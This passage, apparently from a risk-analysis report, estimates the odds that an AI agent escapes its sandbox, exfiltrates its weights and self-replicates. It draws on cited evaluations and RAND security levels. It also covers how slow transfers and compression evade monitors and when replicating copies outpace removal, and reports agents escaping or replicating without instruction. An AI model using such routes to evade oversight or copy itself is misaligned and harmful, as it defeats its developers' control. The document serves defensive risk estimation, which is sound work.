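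In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a staging copy of AISI's research platform, where it tries out changes. They found several real problems, including an unnoticed misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because people guided the search, the exercise doesn't give a success rate for an agent working alone. Zero Energy comes closer to giving one, because AISI planted no route in it and the Astra models found their own.

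The share of sandboxes with a usable flaw therefore depends partly on the agent. In the invented example, a model that always exploited the unpatched flaw would raise the total only to 0.13. A model that could also find flaws unknown to the developer might raise it much further, and an audit of known weaknesses would not reveal that risk.

### Nobody watching

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responds to an attack. An analyst might therefore want to reduce both scores before using them.

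That could count monitoring twice, because the tree's third stage (probability 0.2) already covers whether anyone stops the agent in time. Automatic blocks belong in the first two stages and responses to alarms in the third.

The 0.2 still has to describe agents that behave like those in the network test. An agent with no reason to be quiet may succeed by methods that would alert a real security team within minutes, while one that tries to hide may be slower or fail more often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that network attack and evasion skills can improve separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but their evasion scores were almost the same, at 52% and 51%. These are averages over short challenges, so 52% isn't the chance of evading a particular team. Still, they give some reason to expect that monitoring will weaken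 more slowly than network barriers.

Speed matters too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If an alarm goes off at six in the evening and nobody reads it until nine the next morning, the agent has had 15 hours, almost as long as the median run.

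It is debatable how closely Zero Energy's other defences resembled a good company's. Help Net Security lists several gaps: AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were better protected. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw no proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A developer should therefore compare its own network with the list of gaps before deciding whether to raise or lower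 the score.

### Taking over a network and reaching the internet

AISI's networks do not measure whether a model can get a response from the public internet, which the tree's second stage requires. AISI ran every evaluation without internet access, and the goal in Zero Energy was administrative control of the research systems.

Reaching the internet could be much easier than taking over the network, because an agent may need only one machine with a connection. In the first test of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. If a machine with internet access had been within reach after 15 steps, some of those seven attempts would probably have reached the internet.

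It could also be harder, because if no machine on the network has an outside connection, an agent could take over all of them and still be offline, unless its new powers let it change the network's rules. So neither 3 of 10 nor 12 of 12 can be used directly as the probability for the second branch. A developer can measure that probability by placing a harmless stand-in for the internet outside a copy of its own network and counting the runs in which the agent gets a response from it.

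### Agents nobody told to escape

The attempt frequency already accounts for whether an agent tries, so the analyst should not reduce the branch probability for that again. But an agent that strays while doing another task may not try as hard as one told to escape. It may make one attempt at the boundary and then return to its task.

Effort varied widely even among instructed agents. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its budget in 92% of its failed runs on SandboxEscapeBench, while Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 also refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and succeeded in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Unwillingness may also explain part of the gap. If so, and if the model were more willing when escaping served its own task, the 27% success rate would understate its ability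 to escape in that situation.

One way to correct for effort is to estimate the success rate at the token budget that unprompted attempts use. Marchand and colleagues report how often each model would have succeeded if they had stopped it earlier, and find that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and its success rate falls 15 points with each tenfold cut (invented numbers). If unprompted attempts in the developer's logs typically last 25,000 tokens, the estimate falls 30 points to 20%. The pattern holds only on average over many weaknesses. For a single weakness, the chance of success may jump from zero to nearly 100% at some budget, so repeated failures with few tokens don't rule out an escape with more.

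The safeguards in a test should also match those in the system being modelled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, unlike the models in public use. These scores are therefore probably too high for a public product, but they may be right for a developer's own tests. As Gold explains, companies often remove a model's guardrails in the sandbox to see its full capabilities.

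Anthropic's instructed sandbox test adds little to the estimate because Gold does not say how many times the company tried. One success in one try would give an interval from 2.5% to 100%, and one in 50 would give 0.05% to 11%. The July agents escaped without being instructed to, so the probability for uninstructed agents is above zero, but the number of tries is unknown in that case too.

### How quickly the numbers go out of date

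AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had become too easy. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

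Harder tests have not stayed hard for long. AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and, according to Engadget, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

A list of events that would invalidate a branch probability is therefore more useful than an expiry date. Beside the probability, the analyst can record the test date, the counts of successes and attempts, and the test conditions: the model's checkpoint, tools, budget and safeguards, the defences, and the starting position. A change in any of these conditions is a reason to test again. The checkpoint matters because Mythos Preview's results changed without the release of a new model.

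A first retest can be small. Suppose the recorded probability is 10%, and the developer tests each new checkpoint ten times and orders a full re-evaluation if four or more runs succeed. If the true rate is still 10%, this rule raises a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the true rate has risen to 50%, the rule detects the change 83% of the time. It would often miss a rise to 20%, which takes far more runs to detect.

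Old results can still inform the estimate for a new model if the two models are similar. For Mythos Preview, pooling both sets of runs on The Last Ones gives 9 of 20, or 45%, while discarding the older set gives 6 of 10, or 60%. Counting each older run as half a run gives 7.5 of 15, or 50%. No such weighting can account for a sudden jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

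In the running example, suppose a new model raises the probability of a usable sandbox flaw from 0.1 to 0.6 and the probability of an open route to the internet from 0.3 to 0.9. The first two branch probabilities become 0.62 and 0.91. Even if the protection around the weights stays the same, they would get out about once every 45 years instead of once every 320.

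## The probability that model weights are copied out

There are tests of whether an agent can leave a sandbox or take over a network, but few published results on what it does next. In the running example, an agent that is online and still running has a 0.0199 chance of copying the weights to outside hardware, but all the numbers used to calculate that figure are invented. To get a better estimate, an analyst can start with the size of the weights file, then look at how the developer protects it, and ask experts about whatever remains.

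### How long the file takes to leave

The time a transfer takes is simple arithmetic, with eight bits to a byte:

transfer time = 8 × (size in bytes) / (speed in bits per second)

One terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, takes 8,000 seconds at 1 gigabit a second, which is about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second it takes 9.3 days. The research organisation RAND (2024) put the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. (An agent that copies only its text files and calls the model through an API has no such wait.)

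The probability on this branch therefore depends on whether the transfer finishes before someone stops it, and the previous stage needs a deadline that fits the transfer time. If "not stopped in time" means not stopped within a day, the weights could be copied long before the deadline at 1 gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second, an agent still running after a day has more than eight days of copying left. The chance that someone notices during those eight days is part of the weights branch, and counting it in the previous stage as well would make the total probability too low.

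If someone is equally likely to stop the transfer at any moment, the chance that it finishes first is

P(finish) = e^(−t/m)

where t is the transfer time and m is the average time until someone stops it.

RAND lists the size of the weights as a reason why theft is easier to monitor or prevent. This applies best to fast transfers. A slow one may look much like ordinary traffic, so m probably rises as the speed falls. Some models are also smaller than a terabyte, and engineers can compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. The table compares a full terabyte with a 100-gigabyte copy.

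| Speed | Average time until stopped (invented) | Time for 1 TB | 1 TB finishes | 100 GB finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 1 hour | 2.2 hours | 11% | 80% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1 day | 22 hours | 40% | 91% |
| 10 megabits a second | 30 days | 9.3 days | 73% | 97% |

With these alarm times, the slowest transfer is the most likely to succeed, and a monitor that watches only for sudden bursts of traffic would miss it. Counting the total data sent over weeks or months removes the advantage of going slowly. To compress the weights, the agent has to run a program with access to all of them, which a developer can restrict or monitor. If the compressed copy runs, it should count as a copy under the tree's criterion.

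In the example, the agent opens the weight store with probability 0.109, using either the store credential (C) or the administrator credential (K). If the developer had no limit on outgoing data and relied on someone noticing a 10-megabit transfer, the branch probability would be 0.109 × 0.73, or about 0.08, four times the original 0.0199.

### Capping what can leave

A hard cap changes the race completely. RAND grades security in five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should withstand. At SL4 it wants hardware to limit everything that leaves the place where the weights are stored, and offers 5% of the size of the weights per year as an example. A full copy would then take 20 years. At SL5 no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, so a terabyte would take 20 months and a 100-gigabyte copy two. (For any model under 12 terabytes, that monthly figure is actually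 looser than 5% a year. SL5 includes all of SL4's controls, though, and adds review by several people.)

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful tool that need not hamper legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to that work. Arithmetic helps explain the worry about damage. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, which at four bytes per token allows about 400 tokens a second, far fewer than a popular product would need. RAND allows several protected sites with a copy each, so the developer could serve more customers by adding sites. But if each site has its own allowance, 20 sites can together send out as much data in a year as a full copy of the model contains.

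RAND says that choosing the right threshold needs more research. Where a strict cap is practical, it improves the estimate more than any amount of data about agents, because the probability of the event "failed limit on outgoing data" (E) falls to the chance that the hardware fails or somebody installs it wrongly. The remaining risk is that the weights leave by a path the cap doesn't cover.

### From a list of attacks to a probability

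The report behind those levels, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. For each method, it estimates how likely each of five kinds of attacker would be to succeed, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

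An agent that has escaped inside a company is probably most like the middle group, which contains criminal syndicates and insiders. Some of that group's scores look alarming compared with the example's.

| Method | RAND's estimate for the middle group | Closest event in the example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials | 60–80% | C, 0.1 |
| Expanding access already gained | over 80% | K, 0.01 |
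| Exploiting a wrong configuration | 40–60% | E, 0.1 |
| Finding a less secure extra copy | 40–60% | none |

Changing only C's value from 0.1 to 0.7 would raise the branch probability from 0.0199 to 0.079, and the weights would be copied out about once every 80 years instead of once every 320.

That substitution would be a mistake for most AI developers. The scores are for an average technology company with only the most basic security, facing the most capable attacker in each group, who may have months to work. An attack also counts as successful even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. Multiplying several scores together would not give the chance of theft either, because the experts did not estimate each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps had succeeded.

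The list is more useful for checking the fault tree. The example should probably add an event for a less secure extra copy of the weights, such as one a researcher made for an experiment and forgot. Seven of the 38 methods are physical, including armed break-in and military takeover, and an agent without human accomplices can't use them. Bribery and extortion are harder to dismiss, because an agent might attempt either by message. RAND also warns that money spent against one category does not make up for a gap in another, so the categories should feed into an OR gate in the fault tree.

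A security level doesn't convert directly into a probability. SL3 describes a system that can "likely" stop the middle group of attackers, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3's measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND's requirement for independent security layers fits an event tree well. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and defines a layer as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. Testers can approximate a branch probability by switching off the other layers and attacking the one that remains. They still need to use a strong agent, because an agent that had got through the other layers would be strong.

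In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps working on parts of SL4. She noted that none of this is public, so her estimate is informed opinion.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's statements give some idea of how much an analyst can learn from a developer's own account. In May 2025 the company activated stronger protections, called ASL-3, for some models. Anthropic said that they included limits on outgoing bandwidth, control over the software on staff devices and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. They were meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

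Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls, including bandwidth limits, which it says make transfers of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It doesn't give the limits, so an outsider cannot work out whether a transfer would take hours or years.

Two other controls on the list are relevant to the credentials in the example. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful. Sensitive systems also reject valid credentials if the request comes from outside approved parts of the network. The second control should hinder a thief outside the network, but it may do little against an agent already running in an approved part of it.

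Anthropic also says its protections do not cover state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A research agent at an AI company could have much the same access. If it does, assurances about protection against ordinary criminals are poor evidence for the branch probability that the agent copies the weights out.

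The February report discusses theft of the weights by the model itself, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the extra security on the weights as only a "weak" mitigating factor. It gave more credit to monitoring and to the model's apparent lack of any goal of escaping. It expected that a model planning something so complicated would reveal the plan in its written reasoning and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. It also argued that the benefit of detecting an attempt might outweigh the damage from a successful one. That argument may be reasonable as a view of the consequences, but it does not reduce the probability that the weights are copied.

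Anthropic's AI supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated transcripts containing subtle attacks. In real use it flags about 10,000 items a week, other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reads around 20 transcripts. The 91% measures only whether the supervisor flags an attack. To find m, an analyst would also need to know how soon a person acts on the flag. Because the monitoring works offline, after the event, it could be fast enough to stop a transfer that takes nine days but too slow for one that takes two hours.

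The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and said the change reflected uncertainty. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about hacking also led to changes in the appendix on weight security. Neither "very low" nor "low" comes with a number, so an analyst can't tell whether the change means twice the risk or ten times the risk.

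Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it claims for itself. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company recommends security against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. RAND considered the higher level, SL5, unachievable in 2024, and multipliercg describes in *Securing AI from exfiltration* a task force that is trying to make it a standard companies could adopt.

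### Asking experts properly

Some quantities can't be estimated from file sizes and published controls, such as how often an agent would find a working credential. The analyst has to rely on judgement for these, and some ways of collecting it are better than others.

A structured elicitation begins with a question that every expert will read the same way. For example, the organisers could describe the company's network and ask how many of 1,000 agents that are online and still running after a day would get a working copy of their weights out within two weeks. Asking only whether an AI could steal its own weights would be too loose. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.

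The analyst also asks calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't, such as questions about the results of unpublished security tests. If an expert's 90% ranges are sound, about nine in ten should contain the true answer. An expert with only five out of ten ranges containing the true answer is almost certainly overconfident, since someone with sound ranges would do that badly in about one in 600 sets of ten questions.

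Performance weighting uses these results to decide how much each expert counts. In the best-known version, from the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts get more weight if their ranges contain the truth as often as they should and are narrow. Narrowness matters because an expert could always be right by answering "between 0% and 100%", which gives no useful information.

In an invented example, three experts put the chance of the model weights being copied out at 0.001, 0.02 and 0.2. The plain average is 0.074. If the middle expert did best on the calibration questions and their estimate counts for 80%, with 10% for each of the others, the weighted average is 0.036. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, is 0.016. The analyst should therefore choose the rule before seeing the estimates, because afterwards they could too easily pick the one that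 gives the result they want.

Delphi, a method RAND developed in the 1950s, works in rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The answers usually converge, but they may not become more accurate.

In RAND's study of weight theft, experts gave scores, commented on draft averages and then met in workshops, where they were no longer anonymous to one another. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. RAND set aside any claim that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a certain attack was impossible for a group that had already carried it out. The final scores are a rough average of the experts' judgements, not weighted by tested accuracy, so readers can't tell from them how reliable those judgements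 are.

The experts' level of agreement is a poor guide to whether their estimates are right, because people who share the same training and read the same incident reports can easily agree and be wrong. The experts differed little over ordinary hacking but a great deal over bribery, break-ins and supply chains. Most of them agreed that nobody knew the answer for attacks specific to AI.

These experts also get little feedback, so they have little chance to correct their estimates. RAND found one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. National security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The overconfidence of the 1975 reactor study and AISI's failed forecast about Zero Energy suggest making the upper end of a range generous, though they can't show how well calibrated these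 experts are.

Risk models of AI and cybercrime need this kind of judgement to convert a test score into the probability of a real theft. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration for this step. They also say the field still lacks a way to get calibrated judgements on a large scale and a validated method for estimating real-world risk from laboratory scores.

### A test to replace the 0.0199

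A developer can avoid some of this judgement by testing the stage directly. At SL4, RAND calls for two kinds of exercise. In one, software inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. In the other, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out. The software is good at catching a limit that somebody has accidentally removed, but it won't adapt as an agent would. The human team adapts, but works at human speed.

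A test for the event tree would put an agent in their place, starting where an escaped agent would be. The developer can reuse the copied network and stand-in internet from the second stage's test, adding a file of random numbers as large as the real weights. A smaller file would probably finish copying before security staff could stop it. Staff hold back until the deadline from the previous stage and then respond normally. The result is the share of runs in which the complete file arrives.

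If the true probability is near 2%, the developer needs many runs to estimate it. Three successes in 150 runs would still give a 95% interval from 0.4% to 5.7%. At 10 megabits a second, 150 full transfers one after another would take almost four years, and running them in parallel would create traffic that no single agent would produce.

The developer could save time by testing access to the store separately from the transfer, but the second test has to start with the agents that passed the first, carrying whatever credentials they found. In the example, each step has a probability of 0.109. Multiplying the two gives only 0.012, which is below the 0.0199 probability that both succeed, because the same administrator credential works for both steps. Of the agents that pass the first test, 18.3% would get past the limit, and 0.109 × 0.183 gives 0.0199.

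## What autonomous replication tests say about the last stage

In the event tree's last stage, a stolen copy of the weights keeps running outside without human help. The running example uses an invented probability of 0.25 for this stage. Since 2023 researchers have repeatedly tested whether agents can start a copy, and success rates have risen quickly. There is much less evidence on what happens to a copy afterwards.

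### When the agent already has a machine

In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to autonomous replication, and the agents completed only the easiest. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* gives their success rates over ten trials as 50% and 90% respectively.

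The Fudan team told the models to replicate, gave them software for operating the computer, and supplied hardware with no defences, so a model only had to install a program it already had on a machine it already controlled. The agents did deal with setbacks by themselves, for example by shutting down programs that got in the way or restarting the machine to clear an error. A copy running without human help would need that ability. In March 2025, Fudan researchers reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves.

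*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, describes AISI's 2025 benchmark, which covers more of the stage. Its 201 tasks fall into four areas: acquiring resources, copying weights out, installing copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines. The best models then were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies and keep access. AISI cautioned that a model that passed every task separately might still fail to replicate from start to finish.

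### Breaking in first

The safety group Palisade Research then tested a longer sequence in one run (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). It told agents to break into a second machine, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%).

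Almost all of the improvement came after the break-in.

| Runs that reached each step | Opus 4 (36 runs) | Opus 4.5 (37 runs) | Opus 4.6 (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled the second machine | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights to it | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the software that runs the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 | 6 | 29 |

A test of hacking skill alone would have rated the three models as equals.

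None of the agents copied itself, however, because Anthropic keeps their weights on its own servers. They instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 119 gigabytes of files. The 81% is therefore the chance that a strong model installs a weaker one. When the Qwen model tried to copy itself from the same starting position, it succeeded in only 9 of 47 runs (19%), so any further copying after Opus 4.6 installed it would succeed at that lower rate.

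Air and colleagues also tested whether copies can make copies. They saved a successful Qwen copy and had it attack another machine, then repeated this with one of the resulting copies. The success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of three would succeed about 0.1% of the time (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). In a separate demonstration, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

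The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test machines to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that the researchers told the models to replicate, equipped them and pointed them at weak systems. Air and colleagues concede most of this, including that each machine had one easy flaw and no defensive layers, and that the prompt named the target. They reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that hacking skill is advancing independently. This is a fair defence of the table's lower rows, but 81% is still not a plausible success rate against a defended company.

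Refusals have an extra effect at this stage because a line of copies continues only if each new copy is as willing to act as the first agent. In the third round, the Qwen copies refused in 327 of 421 runs. Counting these refusals as failures lowers the success rate from 6% to 1.4%.

Agents may also replicate to do an ordinary job. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested agents that managed a realistic computer cluster, with goals such as balancing its workload. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in that study tried to replicate under operational pressure, whereas AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations by the end of 2025. An extra copy can be a sensible way to share a workload, so the cluster result is weak evidence of how often an agent would leave its sandbox to make one.

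### Multiplying the parts

Multiplying scores from separate tests can overstate the overall success rate, as Air and colleagues' records show. The Qwen agent took control of the target machine in 30 of 47 runs, or 64%. It was then supposed to hand over to a second agent, which would do the copying. The second agent succeeded in 9 of the 15 runs in which it started, or 60%. Multiplying the two scores gives 38%, twice the actual rate of 19%, because it leaves out the handover, which failed in half of the runs that reached it. Two teams testing hacking and copying separately would not have measured the handover.

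Long tasks also cause failures that short tests cannot reveal. Failures after the handover usually happened because the agent ran out of space in its context window or the transfer timed out.

Scores from RepliBench are even harder to multiply, because a pass meant at least one success in ten tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half of the time on 15 of the 20 task families. If every try has the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance of passing corresponds to only 6.7% per try. Multiplying across four such steps gives about 6% if the agent gets ten tries at each step, but about 0.002% if it gets only one. Neither figure would be right for an agent that can retry some steps but not others.

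The success rates of successive steps can be multiplied when each rate counts only the runs that passed the previous step. Import AI (2026) describes a prototype worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, built by a team from the University of Toronto and other institutions. The worm runs an open-weight model on the machines it takes over and uses that model to plan an attack on the next one. On a test network of Linux, Windows and household devices, it found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those and copied itself in about 88% of the remaining cases. Multiplying these rates gives about 37%, the overall success rate per attack. The researchers had given the worm ready-made tools for the copying step, so an agent without them would probably succeed at that step less than 88% of the time.

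Fudan's 2026 penetration tests, in which agents tried to break into computers, covered more targets, with success rates from 10.7% to 69.3% across 300 servers. Those rates could help estimate how easily a copy would reach new machines, but not how long it would stay on them.

### Copies on household devices

Palisade's copies needed the expensive processors found in data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic investigated whether cheap household devices would be enough. They connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes, and the 2.5 million tokens that Marchand and colleagues allowed for each sandbox escape would take 74 days.

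In another experiment, an agent had to spread through eight simulated Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The researchers left the devices open to anyone who connected, so the agent didn't have to break in. According to the Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), they left out the break-in deliberately because earlier studies had shown that small models could do it.

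Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains why this was not self-replication. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not fit on the devices. It ran on one separate server, and turning that server off would have stopped the spread. GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on each device, a model about a hundredth of its own size. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

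Michael Bailey made a similar objection in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, saying that splitting a model across devices is "not full propagation". Bailey is a professor at Georgia Tech who co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked household devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordinating program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere.

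Zhou and Freeman do not claim to have built a complete replicator. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their caution that the open devices make the results an upper bound. Their argument rests on how fast small models are improving. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps, though they make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence. One with nine billion got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman projected that, at the historical rate of improvement, small models would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

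Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the work interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration", and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who said of the likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". They object mainly to treating the scenario as a crisis or a prediction, and the experiments support neither. The projection could still prove right, but matching GLM-5.2 would only mean succeeding at a test in which access was left open.

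Saxton tried a much smaller model, with one billion parameters, on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory. The model had a list of three devices it could control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and did not exist. One evening's test at home is weak evidence, but a replicator that made such mistakes would waste many of its attempts.

### How many copies each copy makes

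Any single copy will probably stop eventually, because owners reset machines, bills go unpaid and defenders find intruders. Replication lasts only if the copies replace their losses. Let R be the average number of new working copies that one copy starts before it stops. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, even a slow network of infected devices could keep growing if each device infected enough others.

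If R is below one, the copies eventually die out. They can still become numerous first, since one copy leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) copies, counting itself, which is ten when R = 0.9.

If R is above one, the copies can multiply indefinitely, but bad luck may still finish them off early. Suppose the number of new copies that each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. A copy's line dies out only if the lines of all its successors do, so the probability q of dying out satisfies

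q = e^(−R(1 − q))

At R = 1.5, the smallest solution is about 0.42. Roughly half of that is the chance that the original copy makes no successors, which is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22.

| R | One copy's line dies out | Five separate lines all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that the five lines fail independently. Copies of the same model that use the same software share weaknesses, so a defender who learns to recognise one may find them all. The 42% chance of dying out at R = 1.5 also assumes that the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution. If copies instead make successors at a steady rate and removal is equally likely at any moment, a few long-lived copies produce most of the successors, and the chance of dying out is 1/R, or 67%.

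Air and colleagues' results suggest that R might depend on how many vulnerable servers a copy can reach. At the 6% success rate of the third round, a copy needs an average of about 16 tries to make one successor. They put the time for a replication at 30 to 60 minutes and the typical time a company takes to detect an intruder at 10 days. A copy that attacked a new server every hour for 10 days would make about 15 successors, but only if suitable servers were always within reach. If it found ten in its lifetime, R would be 0.64 and the line would die out. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right processors is probably the main obstacle, but their test left out this step by naming the target.

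R may also change between generations. Zhou and Freeman had copies of the nine-billion-parameter model leave notes for their successors, and the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. But a strong agent that can install only a weaker model, as Opus 4.6 did, has successors with a lower R.

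*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) at least treats persistence as part of replication and grades it separately from copying. Its "R-score" measures a model's overall ability, so it isn't the R defined here and has no threshold at one.

### Removing copies faster than they spread

Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator on household devices has no central point to shut off, as does Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Defenders can still stop it if they can bring R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, below one. If each copy makes 1.5 others, they need to prevent slightly more than a third of those. In general, they need to prevent a share greater than 1 − 1/R.

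Internet providers have done something like this before. They notified customers with Mirai infections and restricted their connections to a short list of safe websites. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that isolating infected networks cleared 92% of the botnet in 14 days. If the chance of removal was constant, infections lasted about 5.5 days on average, and half were gone in less than four.

That can serve as a rough test for a slow AI worm. Centrum.cz puts the time needed just to get a model running on a new device at 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. Suppose a copy makes one successor at a time, each taking g days, and has an average life of m days. Then

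R = 1 / (e^(g/m) − 1)

if every try works. With the Mirai removal rate, m is 5.5 days, and the results are as follows.

| Time to make a copy | R if every try works | R if half the tries work |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 51 hours | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 71 hours | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 150 hours | 0.5 | 0.2 |

R equals one when making a copy takes as long as defenders take to remove half of the existing copies, which is about 92 hours here. The larger model would probably die out, because its copying time of 71 hours is a best case that excludes finding a device and breaking into it. The smaller one might survive, but small models cannot yet complete the whole sequence reliably. The comparison assumes that providers everywhere would act as quickly as they did against Mirai. A worm that changed its behaviour might also be harder to recognise, and Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to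 adapt to such defences.

Splitting a model across devices makes it easier to remove. If a copy needs all 15 TV boxes and each has a 5% chance of going offline in a given week (an invented figure), the copy has a 46% chance of lasting the week. Spare devices would improve those odds, but each copy would then need more than 15.

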